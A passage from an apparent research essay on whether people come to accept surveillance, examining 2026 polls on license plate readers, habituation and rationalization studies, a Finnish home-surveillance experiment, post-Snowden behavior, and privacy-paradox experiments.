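Conditions built into a question can also inflate the result. Security Sales & Integration's *Three-Quarters of Americans Want 'On/Off' Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026) describes a Harris Poll, commissioned by the security camera seller LiveView Technologies, in which 79 percent accepted businesses using facial recognition to check for people on a list of violent offenders. Almost anyone would want a shop to know that a violent offender has walked in, but the shop has to scan everyone to find out, and the figure doesn't measure how people feel about that.

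### The turn against license plate readers

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars and records each plate with the time and place. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety of Atlanta, also logs a car's make, model, color and direction, and its cameras can pick out bumper stickers, according to Carbonaro's *How Flock Cameras Could Hit Home Sales*. Police agencies can search the records and share them with one another. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, counts more than 100,000 Flock cameras in the United States. The company put the number at over 120,000 in Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

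*Community Support for License Plate Recognition* (2014) reports a random-sample survey of 457 residents. The survey found substantial support for many police uses of license plate readers, although respondents apparently knew little about the technology or how police used it. Eleven years later, a YouGov survey found that a majority of Americans still supported the cameras.

Opinion had turned by August 2026, when a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, shared exclusively with The Washington Post, found that 46 percent opposed the cameras in their communities and 38 percent supported them, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch's account. Support had fallen from a majority by at least 12 points in about a year, a larger change than approval of wiretapping showed in two decades. Slashdot gives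 neither the exact 2025 figure nor the wording of the questions, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

Other polls from the same weeks gave different results on how far opinion had moved. CivicScience, a market research company, found more support than opposition in August. The National Policing Institute, a nonprofit that researches policing, surveyed 1,435 adults for *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* and found a clear majority against police use of the readers in respondents' own communities. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, also found a clear majority against this in *What the Flock?* (2026), a poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted by Global Strategy Group.

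| Poll | Published in 2026 | Support | Oppose | Undecided or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivicScience | August | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| YouGov, reported by Slashdot | August | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| National Policing Institute | September | 35% | 54% | 11% |
| Navigator Research | September | 30% | 53% | 17% |

The table appears to show support collapsing over a few weeks. Some of that drop may be real, but the four pollsters each asked a different question of a different kind of sample, and two published within days of each other. Ditton's result suggests that earlier questions in each survey may also have affected the answers. Navigator, for example, also asked respondents how concerned the cameras made them, which could have lowered support if those questions came first.

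The sponsor's choice of question can matter even more. In May, the camera manufacturer Hanwha Vision reported in *Public aid or public worry?* (Yu, 2026) that 77.9 percent of Americans supported license plate readers. That total includes 34.8 percent who supported them only with strict rules. Without that group, support is 43 percent, the same as CivicScience's figure.

One pollster, Data for Progress, which is also progressive, repeated its question after only a month. Carbonaro reports that 41 percent of likely voters had an unfavorable view of Flock cameras in August and 52 percent in September, while the share who had not heard enough to have an opinion fell from 37 to 24 percent. If everyone else was favorable, favorable views also rose, from 22 to 24 percent, and the unfavorable share of people with an opinion rose only from 65 to 68 percent. Unfavorable views grew mainly because more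 people learned about the cameras and most of them disliked what they learned, rather than because people changed their minds.

This complicates the idea that people accept surveillance as they get used to it. Millions of drivers had passed the cameras every day for years, but Yu writes that they mostly didn't notice them. The earlier support came largely from people who didn't know the cameras were there and so could hardly have gotten used to them. News coverage changed this in 2026. After reports that police officers had misused the cameras and that an agency had searched for a woman who had traveled for an abortion, Navigator Research found that 61 percent of voters had heard about the cameras. That was more than had heard about the coming cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

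### Who objects, and to what

Opposition to license plate readers crosses party lines more than opposition to National Security Agency surveillance, which has tended to switch parties when the presidency does. Navigator Research found that majorities of independents (70 percent), Democrats (66 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) were concerned about the readers. Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's MAGA movement were the only group in which more people supported police use than opposed it, by 46 to 40 percent. Before the midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned against the cameras, and both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania said they supported a ban, according to Associated Press' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026). Support still differed by party in CivicScience's poll, with 59 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats in favor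 of the readers.

Opinions differ more by age. The National Policing Institute found that 67.6 percent of people aged 25 to 34 opposed license plate readers, compared with 40.6 percent of those 65 and over, the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents. Navigator Research found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 57 percent of voters under 35 opposed and 50 percent of those 55 and over. A shifted baseline, in which younger people accept the surveillance they grew up with, would produce the reverse. The gap matches the one in earlier polls on police access to phones.

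Support for the cameras depends heavily on their purpose. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3 percent accepted their use to find missing or abducted children, but 17.7 percent accepted their use to monitor protests. Purpose also mattered in an earlier YouGov poll, *Would you support or oppose the sharing of license‑plate reader data* (2025), from the year when a majority still favored the readers. YouGov asked 8,832 adults whether local governments should share the data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. If the published shares follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition, 40 percent were in favor and 45 percent against.

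These differences bear on the most worrying part of the normalization claim, that people who get used to one practice will set a looser limit on the next. Someone can accept a search for an abducted child and still reject the tracking of protesters. But neither survey followed the same people over time, so the results can't show whether individuals' limits loosened. A camera installed to find abducted children can also be used to track protesters without anyone consulting the public again.

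By September 2026, arguments did little to shift opinion. When the National Policing Institute gave some respondents accurate but one-sided messages, their policy preferences moved by 4.4 points in one direction and 3 points in the other. These shifts were far smaller than the effects of question order in Glasgow or of mentioning court approval in Pew's 2013 experiment, though the studies measured different things. One plausible reason is that people had by then heard enough about plate readers to have made up their minds.

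Safeguards raised support more than arguments did. When respondents were asked what would most raise their confidence, 41.8 percent chose independent external audits. If their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, 57.5 percent said they would support license plate readers more, and 2.9 percent said they would support them less. Polls elsewhere also found support for limits. New Jersey residents were split on the readers, but 66 percent wanted police to delete all the data after six months, and 23 percent did not, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026). In a poll described in The Highland County Press' *Poll*, most registered voters wanted the cameras confined to serious crimes and emergencies, or used with limits that protect privacy.

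Some opponents have acted on their views rather than resigning themselves to the cameras. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 11.6 percent said unease about the cameras had influenced their routes or choice of trips in the previous twelve months. Carbonaro reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the loan marketplace LendingTree, in which 29 percent said they would rule out living in a neighborhood whose plate reader policy they disliked. Some buyers consider the cameras an amenity, so the 29 percent may include people who would avoid neighborhoods without them.

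### Opposing the cameras and keeping them

In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54 percent of respondents opposed police use of plate readers in their community, yet nearly 60 percent favored keeping existing programs, according to Police1's *Survey* (2026). Supporters and the undecided together made up 45.6 percent of respondents. Even if all of them favored keeping existing programs, about 14 percent of respondents, or at least one opponent in four, must have opposed plate readers but favored keeping the programs already in place.

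This may be a status quo effect, in which people prefer an arrangement partly because it is already in place. Removing a camera means giving up whatever it does, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They may also assume somebody had a good reason to install it. Pew's 2013 surveys may show a similar effect, since more people approved of the government's existing data collection than supported even the most favorably described hypothetical program.

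Unlike habituation, a status quo effect requires no repetition, so it could operate on the day a camera goes up, and on people who have never noticed one. This may matter to a city council, because a majority that would have voted down a proposed system may vote to keep it once it is running. Whoever installs a system first would then have an advantage, whatever the public thinks of surveillance in general.

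But the two figures have a simpler explanation. Opponents who want stricter rules may see a reformed program as better than none. Since more than half of respondents said safeguards would raise their support, many who chose to keep existing programs may have had a changed version in mind. Others may object to license plate readers in general and still want police to be able to use existing ones to look for a missing child. Both views are consistent, and people could hold either without being influenced by the mere fact that the cameras exist.

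A split-sample experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters would describe the same system, with identical rules and costs, to everyone. They would tell half the sample that their town was considering installing it, and the other half that their town already had it and was considering removing it. If support for the system were clearly higher in the second half, the difference would reflect a preference for the status quo. The September survey compared answers to two different questions, so its evidence is only suggestive.

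Some local governments have ended their license plate reader programs, despite whatever pull the status quo has. Common Dreams reported that councils ended 82 Flock contracts between 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. In August, the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that opposes warrantless use of the readers, opened a database of local governments that had canceled or declined to renew such contracts since the start of 2025. The ACLU, which campaigns against the cameras, lists cases by state. In Arizona, Flagstaff's council voted unanimously in December 2025 to cancel, and Chandler's announced in August 2026 that it would stop using the cameras.

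### Whether older technologies are better accepted

In the latest figures for each technology, 63 percent of Americans supported cameras in public places (2024), 46 percent thought widespread police use of facial recognition was a good idea (2021), and between 30 and 43 percent supported license plate readers (2026). Cameras, the oldest and most familiar of the three, have the most support, which seems to fit the theory, but the figures come from different questions in different years. License plate readers are not new either. Police were already using them, with substantial public support, by the time of the 2014 survey, which suggests that a technology can lose support as it ages.

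Street cameras were popular in Britain before they were common, and support dipped after they were installed. In the United States, support has been flat since 2016. Neither country's polls show acceptance growing with exposure. Ranking surveillance technologies by age partly reflects how much support each had at the start, and a camera that watches a street corner has always been less intrusive than a system that can follow one car across a country.

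Acceptance can rise steadily without habituation, because unpopular systems tend to disappear. Suppose that 100 towns of equal size install plate readers, and that 70 percent of residents approve in half of the towns and 30 percent in the other half. Average approval is 50 percent. If the towns with 30 percent approval cancel their contracts, a poll of people living with plate readers will then find 70 percent approval, although nobody has changed their mind. A national sample avoids part of this error by including residents of towns that removed the cameras, but they are then answering a different question, about something they no longer live with.

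Other systems survive because someone changes them. According to the Congressional Research Service, concerns about misuse and government surveillance led Flock to update its privacy and accountability safeguards, although some critics doubt that the changes will have much effect. Google Street View returned to Germany and still let people have their homes blurred. If approval of license plate readers recovers in the next few years, some of the people who approve will be judging cameras that keep less data under tighter rules, and they may still judge the older cameras as they did before.

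Leaders of 21 American law enforcement agencies say the backlash over license plate readers has changed how they will adopt every new technology, according to the National Policing Institute's *Police Leaders Are Building Their Own License Plate Reader Safeguards* (2026). If they follow through, the next device will reach the public with limits that earlier objectors won. Its early poll numbers may look better than the plate reader's for that reason, and a pollster comparing the two would need to account for the different rules.

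## How repeated exposure changes what people accept

Polls on cameras and license plate readers show no steady rise in acceptance as people live with the technology. But those polls did not follow the same people over time, so individuals' views may still have changed. The argument that exposure changes individuals' views rests mainly on psychology experiments about repetition and a few studies that followed people over months.

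### Ceasing to notice and coming to approve

*Normalizing Surveillance* (2021), by the philosopher Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee, distinguishes two processes that "normalization" can refer to. In what they call unexceptional habituation, people encounter a surveillance system so often that it seems mundane, and they stop thinking critically about it. In favorably disposed normalization, being routinely watched inclines people to find surveillance acceptable or even desirable.

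Favorably disposed normalization, in which repeated exposure makes people more accepting of surveillance, is a much stronger claim than that people stop noticing it. A commuter may stop noticing the cameras at her station and still have the same opinion about whether the railway should have them as she did on the day they went up. The stronger claim requires her opinion to have changed because of the exposure itself, rather than because the cameras caught a thief or she found out who can see the footage.

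Someone who has come to approve of one surveillance system may also welcome the next. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan imagine a school that starts with fitness trackers in gym class, then monitors pupils' brain activity for signs of engagement, and finally feeds full brain scans to a machine-learning system that tailors lessons.

Selinger's confidence in the stronger claim has varied. The abstract of his paper with Rhee says that widespread surveillance "typically will lead people to become favorably disposed toward it", and cites moral psychology as support. *Privacy Nicks*, which he co-wrote later, calls the idea intuitively plausible but concedes that nobody yet knows whether the process exists, how widespread it is or whether it carries over from one setting to another.

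### Mere exposure

The simplest proposed cause is that people come to like what they encounter often. The psychologist Robert Zajonc tested this in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-like characters, and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People guessed that the words and characters they had seen more often had more positive meanings, and they said they would like the men in the familiar photographs more. A related finding, the illusory truth effect, is that people are more likely to believe a false claim if they have seen it before.

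Zajonc's experiments did not involve surveillance. His participants had no reason to object to nonsense words, which are harmless to read. Liking something is also different from permitting it. An office worker may like a familiar security guard and still think he should not search her bag.

Mere exposure also requires people to encounter the technology. They encounter street cameras and phones that unlock by scanning their faces every day, but they don't encounter wiretaps, so mere exposure can't explain changes in opinion about wiretapping, except perhaps through the news. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan suggest in *Privacy Nicks* that Apple's Face ID, which checks a face against a scan stored on the phone, may predispose people to accept systems that identify strangers. They cite studies in which people who were more familiar with a technology also accepted it more. But people who like a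 technology are more likely to buy it and so become familiar with it, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

### Frequency and what seems normal

A common practice may also come to seem normal, and people may object less to it as a result. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Some people gave the average amount, others the ideal amount, and others the normal amount. The normal amount tended to fall between the other two, which suggests that people's sense of what is normal combines what is common with what is good.

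If people's sense of what is normal combines what they think is common with what they think is right, a practice can come to seem more normal without their standards changing. Suppose residents believe that their town has 100 cameras and should have 20, and they consider the midpoint, 60, normal. If the council installs another 100 cameras, the number they consider normal rises to 110, although they still think the town should have 20.

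Selinger and Rhee think this matters for politics. *Privacy Nicks* gives the example of Facebook: someone who thinks using it is wrong but normal may feel less bad about it than someone who thinks it is wrong and abnormal, and so have less reason to quit. In some circumstances, they write, "beliefs about normality might be more important than moral beliefs." Their argument would explain why a public might disapprove of surveillance in polls but do little about it. It doesn't show that people approve of surveillance more as it becomes common. Bear and Knobe's result even suggests a limit on normalization, because a widespread practice that people think is wrong should seem less normal than its frequency alone would make it.

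Bear and Knobe did not ask about surveillance. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan also cite research on environmental messages as support, such as a 2008 experiment in which hotel guests reused their towels more often if a card told them that most other guests did. The message changed what guests did themselves, but the experiment did not test whether such a message would change what they let a hotel do to them, which is the question that matters for surveillance.

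### Rationalization where leaving is hard

People who are stuck with something they dislike may find reasons to think better of it. Fast and Jago (2020), in *Privacy matters… or does It?*, proposed that this kind of rationalization is eroding concern for privacy. They listed four conditions that encourage it:

- People are aware of how convenient algorithms are.
- They think harm to themselves is unlikely.
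- They meet the bad consequences only after they have begun using a service.
- They feel certain that losing privacy is inevitable.

A Facebook user whose friends are all on Facebook can change her opinion of the company more easily than she can change platforms. Fast and Jago proposed this as a theory and ran no experiment of their own.

The closest experiments concern driving. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. The rest read that it would happen if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the change was certain liked the lower limits more, and those told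 it was only likely liked them less. Both effects came from the students who drove often.

Laurin and colleagues then told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain accepted it, attaching less importance to phoning while driving, while people who read that it was only very likely resisted it, attaching more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

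Other experiments, also on subjects far from surveillance, point the same way. Before the 2000 presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, gave 288 people different impressions of who was likely to win. People with a stake in the result rated an outcome as more desirable when it seemed more likely. If this holds for privacy, hearing repeatedly that privacy is dead could make people more willing to approve of its loss. In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), people who read that their country was hard to leave defended its system more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. One of that paper's three experiments had only 28 participants, all Canadian women, according to the Association for Psychological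 Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*.

Rationalization can also happen very quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies by Laurin. In one, San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favorably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In another, Americans, including people who had wanted someone else to win, viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably in the three days after his first inauguration than they had before it. Laurin concluded that polls about a proposal overestimate the opposition it will meet once it is in force. Rationalization could explain part of the gap that Pew found in 2013 between support for a hypothetical surveillance program and support for the existing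 one.

A shift that takes days can't be the result of years of exposure. It is also not universal. Support for abortion rights grew in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, but attitudes moved less after the court legalized same-sex marriage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

If Laurin's results carry over to surveillance, people would rationalize it most where they see no way to avoid it, as with smartphones, and resist it where the decision still looks reversible. The opposition to license plate readers fits this prediction, since every council that canceled a contract showed others that the cameras need not be permanent. But reports of misuse spread in the same months and could explain the opposition by themselves.

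### Ten households under surveillance

The most direct evidence on living with surveillance comes from a Finnish study, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, by Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012). The researchers fitted ten volunteer households with video cameras and microphones, and logged what residents did on computers, smartphones, televisions and the wireless network, as well as their use of store loyalty cards. Twelve people took part, most of them in their twenties. They filled in questionnaires every month and gave interviews at six and twelve months. The published paper covers the first six months.

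Eleven of the twelve participants in a home surveillance study found that the system caused them annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a press release from Aalto University. Computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras did. Their concerns stopped growing after about three months, as they got more used to the system. One household quit at six months, calling the loss of privacy unbearable. In the end, ten of the twelve said they had become accustomed to the lack of privacy, CNN reported.

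The participants' behavior suggests that they still valued privacy, although CNN's reporter concluded that it "may not be so valuable after all". All but one took steps to escape observation. Some gave up a favorite activity or hid it from the sensors, and some went to internet cafés so that nobody could log their searches. Oulasvirta said that these routines made the home "fragile", because an unexpected social event could upset them. Getting used to the system was partly a matter of learning where it could not see them. By the third month they were exposing less of their lives to the cameras, so their concern might have leveled off even if they minded each recording as much as ever.

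This is good evidence that people can get used to surveillance they dislike, but not that exposure makes them favor it. Oulasvirta and colleagues write that people can become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it". With only twelve participants, each person accounts for about eight percentage points. The researchers recruited them through an internet advertisement, so people who could not bear the idea of cameras at home presumably never applied. The volunteers could also leave, and by Laurin's account people who can leave have less need to rationalize. As Oulasvirta told CNN, people who buy a television that records what they watch are in a different position, because they did not volunteer to be recorded.

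Other studies are less intrusive. *How we browse* (2021) recorded the web browsing of 31 people who knew they were being tracked. The researchers expected participants to be self-conscious at first and then forget about the tracking, which would have changed how they browsed. The time people spent online did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the study, and only two people said they had altered their behavior. Participants may never have minded the tracking, or they may have adjusted before the first day of recording. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no record of participants' browsing before the study.

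Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa would suit a long-term study because they keep a microphone in the home for years. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) found that people's use settles down after a playful start, but that data on use rarely extended beyond days or months. The review recommended repeating earlier studies to learn how owners' views on privacy change over longer periods.

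### After the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's leaks let researchers see how long a sudden warning about surveillance changes behavior. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch (2015) compared Americans' web activity in the three weeks before the first reports on June 6, 2013 with their activity over the next 30 weeks. His search data covered every English-language Bing query from the United States, although he did not report the number of users.

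Interest in privacy rose very little after the first reports on PRISM, a surveillance program. In the first week, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, or three users in every 100,000. The share who searched for PRISM rose by 0.01 points and then fell back to its earlier level. By comparison, the share who searched for Britain's Prince George rose by 0.41 points in the week after his birth that July.

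Other measures rose more but faded within weeks. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 percent and returned to normal by the second week, while views of its surveillance article rose by 75 percent and returned to normal by the fifth. Use of Tor, software that hides browsing by passing it through several relays, rose by up to 10 percent, but only between the third and fifth weeks, and it never gained more than 15,000 American users. Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement stayed higher for all 30 weeks, though Preibusch could not rule out a seasonal pattern. The press kept covering the story throughout.

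These figures are not good evidence that people got used to surveillance. The National Security Agency had been collecting phone records before June 2013, and the collection itself was no more noticeable in August than in May. People were repeatedly exposed to news about it. Someone who has read an encyclopedia article on surveillance has no need to read it again every week, so we can't infer much from a fall in page views about whether that person still objects.

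Interest in privacy could also come back. Searches for "privacy" peaked in the 19th and 28th weeks, at 0.03 and 0.05 points above the starting level. Both increases were at least ten times the rise after the first Snowden reports. In those weeks the press was reporting that Facebook had dropped a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Users could do something about a changed setting but almost nothing about a secret government program, so they may have stayed quiet after June more from resignation than from habituation.

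People's own accounts suggest a larger response. *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Rainie and Madden, 2015) found that nearly two years after the leaks, 87 percent of Americans had heard of the surveillance programs. Of those, 25 percent, or about 22 percent of all adults, said they had changed how they used technology in some way. If many of them had taken up Tor or kept searching for privacy advice, Preibusch's data would have shown it. Some may have changed things he did not measure, such as what they said on the phone. Others may have only intended to change and later remembered doing so.

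### The privacy panic cycle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sees the same pattern as a healthier process. It argues that concerns about a new technology rise sharply early on and recede as people "use, understand, and grow accustomed to" it. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) gives the example of the first portable Kodak camera, which caused alarm when it appeared, though most people now carry a phone camera without worrying about it.

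ITIF supports the idea that repeated exposure increases acceptance with a 2016 Pew survey that asked Americans whether they would trade personal information for various benefits. Workplace cameras, electronic health records and store loyalty cards, which had been around longest, were the most acceptable. Smart thermostats and car insurers' monitoring of driving were among the least acceptable. ITIF also compares Pew's results with older surveys. In 2005, 15 percent agreed with employers using cameras to catch theft, and in 2016, 54 percent found it acceptable. In 2004, 52 percent worried about how much information supermarkets collected, and in 2016, 32 percent found loyalty cards an unacceptable trade.

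The rise in support for workplace cameras is far larger than any change in the General Social Survey's figures on wiretapping. ITIF warns that the surveys used different methods, and a difference in wording alone can produce a gap that large. The loyalty card figures are even harder to compare, because a shopper can worry about what the supermarket knows and still take the discount. Support for license plate readers fell as the technology aged. ITIF did make a testable prediction that if Pew repeated its survey in a few years, concern about the newer technologies would have declined. Only about a quarter of Americans accepted the smart thermostat in Pew's survey, according to CNN, so acceptance had plenty of room to grow.

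ITIF's phrase combines two explanations. People who come to understand a technology may have learned that it does less harm than they feared, while people who grow accustomed to it may have learned nothing. The strongest case for the benign reading is that people become less afraid because they learn that the feared harm does not come. Bob Briscoe, a researcher in communications systems, told CNN that most people have given up some privacy countless times without any trouble and so feel complacent. But he thought their calm was misplaced, because nobody can take back information once it is out, and he could imagine a future government misusing what people had revealed years earlier.

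Briscoe's objection implies that there are limits to what people can learn from experience. A swimmer who has often bathed off one beach without trouble has good evidence that it is safe, because she would have noticed any danger. Someone whose phone has reported her location for ten years has weaker evidence of safety, since the harm may be invisible to her, come later or fall on somebody else. Her situation meets two of the conditions for rationalization that Fast and Jago list, a low perceived chance of harm and delayed consequences.

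### Telling learning from habituation

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, met a public backlash over privacy after its launch in 2013. When other companies announced smart glasses a decade later, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan saw more excitement than alarm, and they inferred in *Privacy Nicks* that norms had shifted. ITIF could cite the same episode as a panic that passed. Concern would have declined under either explanation, so the decline doesn't show which is right.

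A revival of concern after a scandal would not show which explanation is right either. The scandal would give people who had judged a technology harmless reason to reconsider, and it would make people who had merely stopped noticing the technology notice it again. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which the record of harm varies independently of the length of exposure. Suppose two towns install the same cameras in the same year. Residents of one repeatedly learn that officers have used the footage to follow former partners, while an independent audit finds no misuse in the other. If people learn from experience, concern should fall only in the town with the clean record. If they simply get used to the cameras, it should fall in both. Researchers could also study a third town without cameras. If its residents read the clean audit and relax as much as people who live with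 the cameras, the information alone was enough to reduce concern.

Oulasvirta told CNN that his team in the Finnish study could lower the perceived threat to privacy simply by disclosing who was watching and why.

Bongiovanni, Renaud and Aleisa (2020), in *The privacy paradox*, gave 46 people in Saudi Arabia a smart plug that switched a lamp on and off through a phone app. After two hours, the researchers showed them how much data the plug was collecting. Concern rose and trust fell, although only three participants chose to block the plug's unusual outgoing traffic. A month later, concern and trust had returned to their starting levels. The study leaves open whether this happened because participants got used to the idea or because, presumably, nothing bad had happened to them. Favorably disposed normalization would predict that concern eventually falls below its starting point. It had not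 done so after a month, though that is a short time.

Testing whether exposure to cameras makes people favor surveillance in general would take a panel study that surveys the same people before the cameras arrive and for years afterward. Researchers would need to ask how much privacy people think they should have, including from practices their town has not yet adopted. If the claim is true, residents who have lived with cameras for ten years should accept live facial recognition more readily than similar people in towns without cameras who know just as much about it.

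Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan acknowledge in *Privacy Nicks* that the ideal studies are longitudinal and will take time. They argue that the law should not wait for the results, because normalization may have gone too far by then.

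## The privacy paradox and what behavior shows about expectations

Studies that follow the same people for years are scarce, so some researchers have tried to infer people's standards from what they do with their data. People tell pollsters they worry about privacy, then give personal information to shops, apps and social networks for very little in return. This gap is called the privacy paradox. Spyros Kokolakis's research review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2017) cites a study in which internet users valued their browsing history at about 7 euros, the price of a Big Mac meal.

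Some people infer from the paradox that those who give data away do not care about privacy. They rely on the economic principle of revealed preference, which treats choices as a better guide than words to what people want. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, note that some economists had used this principle to conclude that society places little value on privacy. They also note that a prominent internet executive argued in 2010 that less privacy had become the new social norm. If the inference is sound, polls on wiretapping and data collection are a poor guide to normalization, because disapproval could hold steady for decades while people's real standards fell, and only their behavior would show the change.

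### The early experiments

In December 2000, 206 people, nearly all students, came to a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket with their own money. A lottery gave one in ten the right to buy at a 60 percent discount. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, who reported the study in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001), first asked the shoppers about their attitudes to privacy and had them sign a privacy statement. For 118 of them, the statement said that their data would go to an anonymous organization and that the researchers did not know what it would do with the data. The other 88 signed a milder version, which said the data would go to a reputable but unidentified European company and listed their rights under European law.

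An animated shopping assistant called Luci then offered to recommend products based on answers to up to 56 questions. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others were personal, including what shoppers did with their photographs and how photogenic or conceited they thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button.

The 171 shoppers in the final analysis answered 86 percent of the questions on average. In an earlier test, 39 other people had judged about a third of the questions relatively illegitimate for a shop to ask. Even if every refusal had fallen on those questions, the shoppers would have answered more than half of them. The harsher privacy statement made no measurable difference to how much they disclosed. Spiekermann and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by attitude, and the strictest group, the "privacy fundamentalists",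 still answered 86 percent, ten percentage points fewer than the least concerned group. The researchers called this readiness to disclose alarming.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment with a similar result. Nearly 90 percent of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90 percent agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public, so at least three-quarters must have been in both groups. Kokolakis traces the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg and colleagues, who in 2007 compared the information consumers intended to disclose with what they disclosed.

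The largest of these experiments began with a 2014 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that encouraged undergraduates to experiment with Bitcoin. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2017) studied thousands of students as they chose a digital wallet, software for holding the currency. The researchers randomly varied the order of the featured wallets. This small change affected which wallet students adopted, and their choices often contradicted their stated privacy preferences. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy, and reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data.

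Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people don't seem willing to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", although they say they are unhappy about losing it. The MIT results can also suggest that a student's choice of wallet is a poor measure of how much the student values privacy, if the order of a list can change that choice.

### What a disclosure says about a person's values

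The Berlin experiment offers evidence that people who disclose personal information may still care about privacy. Before Luci asked her questions, she invited shoppers to leave their home address. She gave no reason, and shoppers could click a button to continue without leaving one. According to the counts Spiekermann and colleagues published, 27 of the 42 least concerned shoppers left an address (64 percent), compared with 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26 percent) and 8 of the 34 people whose main worry was revealing their identity (24 percent).

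Stated attitudes therefore predicted behavior well when the request was obviously sensitive and participants lost nothing by refusing. They had more to gain from answering Luci's other questions, because the researchers had told them that the search engine would not work properly without truthful answers, and someone looking for a camera had a reason to say how she used one. It is still odd that a quarter of the fundamentalists gave their address to a stranger, but the two groups would not have differed by 38 points if stated concern were empty talk. Other studies found a weaker link. Cofone cites early research on Facebook in which concern about privacy barely predicted who joined or how much they shared.

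The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the inference altogether. In a 2021 article that Cofone summarizes, he argues that the paradox is an illusion that arises when researchers confuse particular decisions with general attitudes. Someone who gives a shoe store her phone number is judging how likely that store is to misuse it and whether a text about her delivery is worth the risk. That judgment is separate from her view of how much privacy people should have. Similarly, a man who drives to work every day accepts a small risk of a fatal crash, but nobody concludes that he does not value his life.

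Solove's distinction shows that people who give up personal data for little in return aren't necessarily indifferent to privacy, but it doesn't show that they care about it either. A skeptic could reply that valuing privacy in general means little if people decide against it in nearly every particular case. A response has to explain why people so often decide that way.

One explanation is that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, which economists call present bias, and so accept a discount now even though they would rather have kept their data. Cofone proposes instead that the cause is uncertainty. A person who discloses something cannot know how likely harm is, because each later sale or theft of the data adds to the risk without her knowledge. She may reasonably take the certain benefit while valuing privacy as much as ever.

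The two explanations, temptation and uncertainty, predict different behavior. A person who knows she is prone to temptation wants to commit herself in advance, as a dieter does by keeping no junk food at home. Someone who is uncertain wants to keep her options open until she learns more. Cofone tested this with 357 Americans, who chose between two Starbucks vouchers as payment for a survey. The $7 voucher required them to let a promotional website publish their name and favorite Starbucks drink, and the $5 voucher did not. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. All vouchers arrived on the same later date, so waiting did not delay the reward. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 in one group, and deciding at once reduced it by the same amount in another.

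| Group | Private voucher, chosen at once | Disclosure voucher, chosen at once | Waited to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone attributes the jump from 22 to 61 percent mainly to a preference for flexibility, and so to uncertainty. But in the last group, waiting also paid a dollar more for the same voucher, so anyone who simply wanted the dollar would have waited too. A fairer comparison is between the seventeen people who gave up a dollar to keep their options open and the twelve who gave up a dollar to lock in the private voucher. A difference of five people between groups of about 120 could easily be due to chance.

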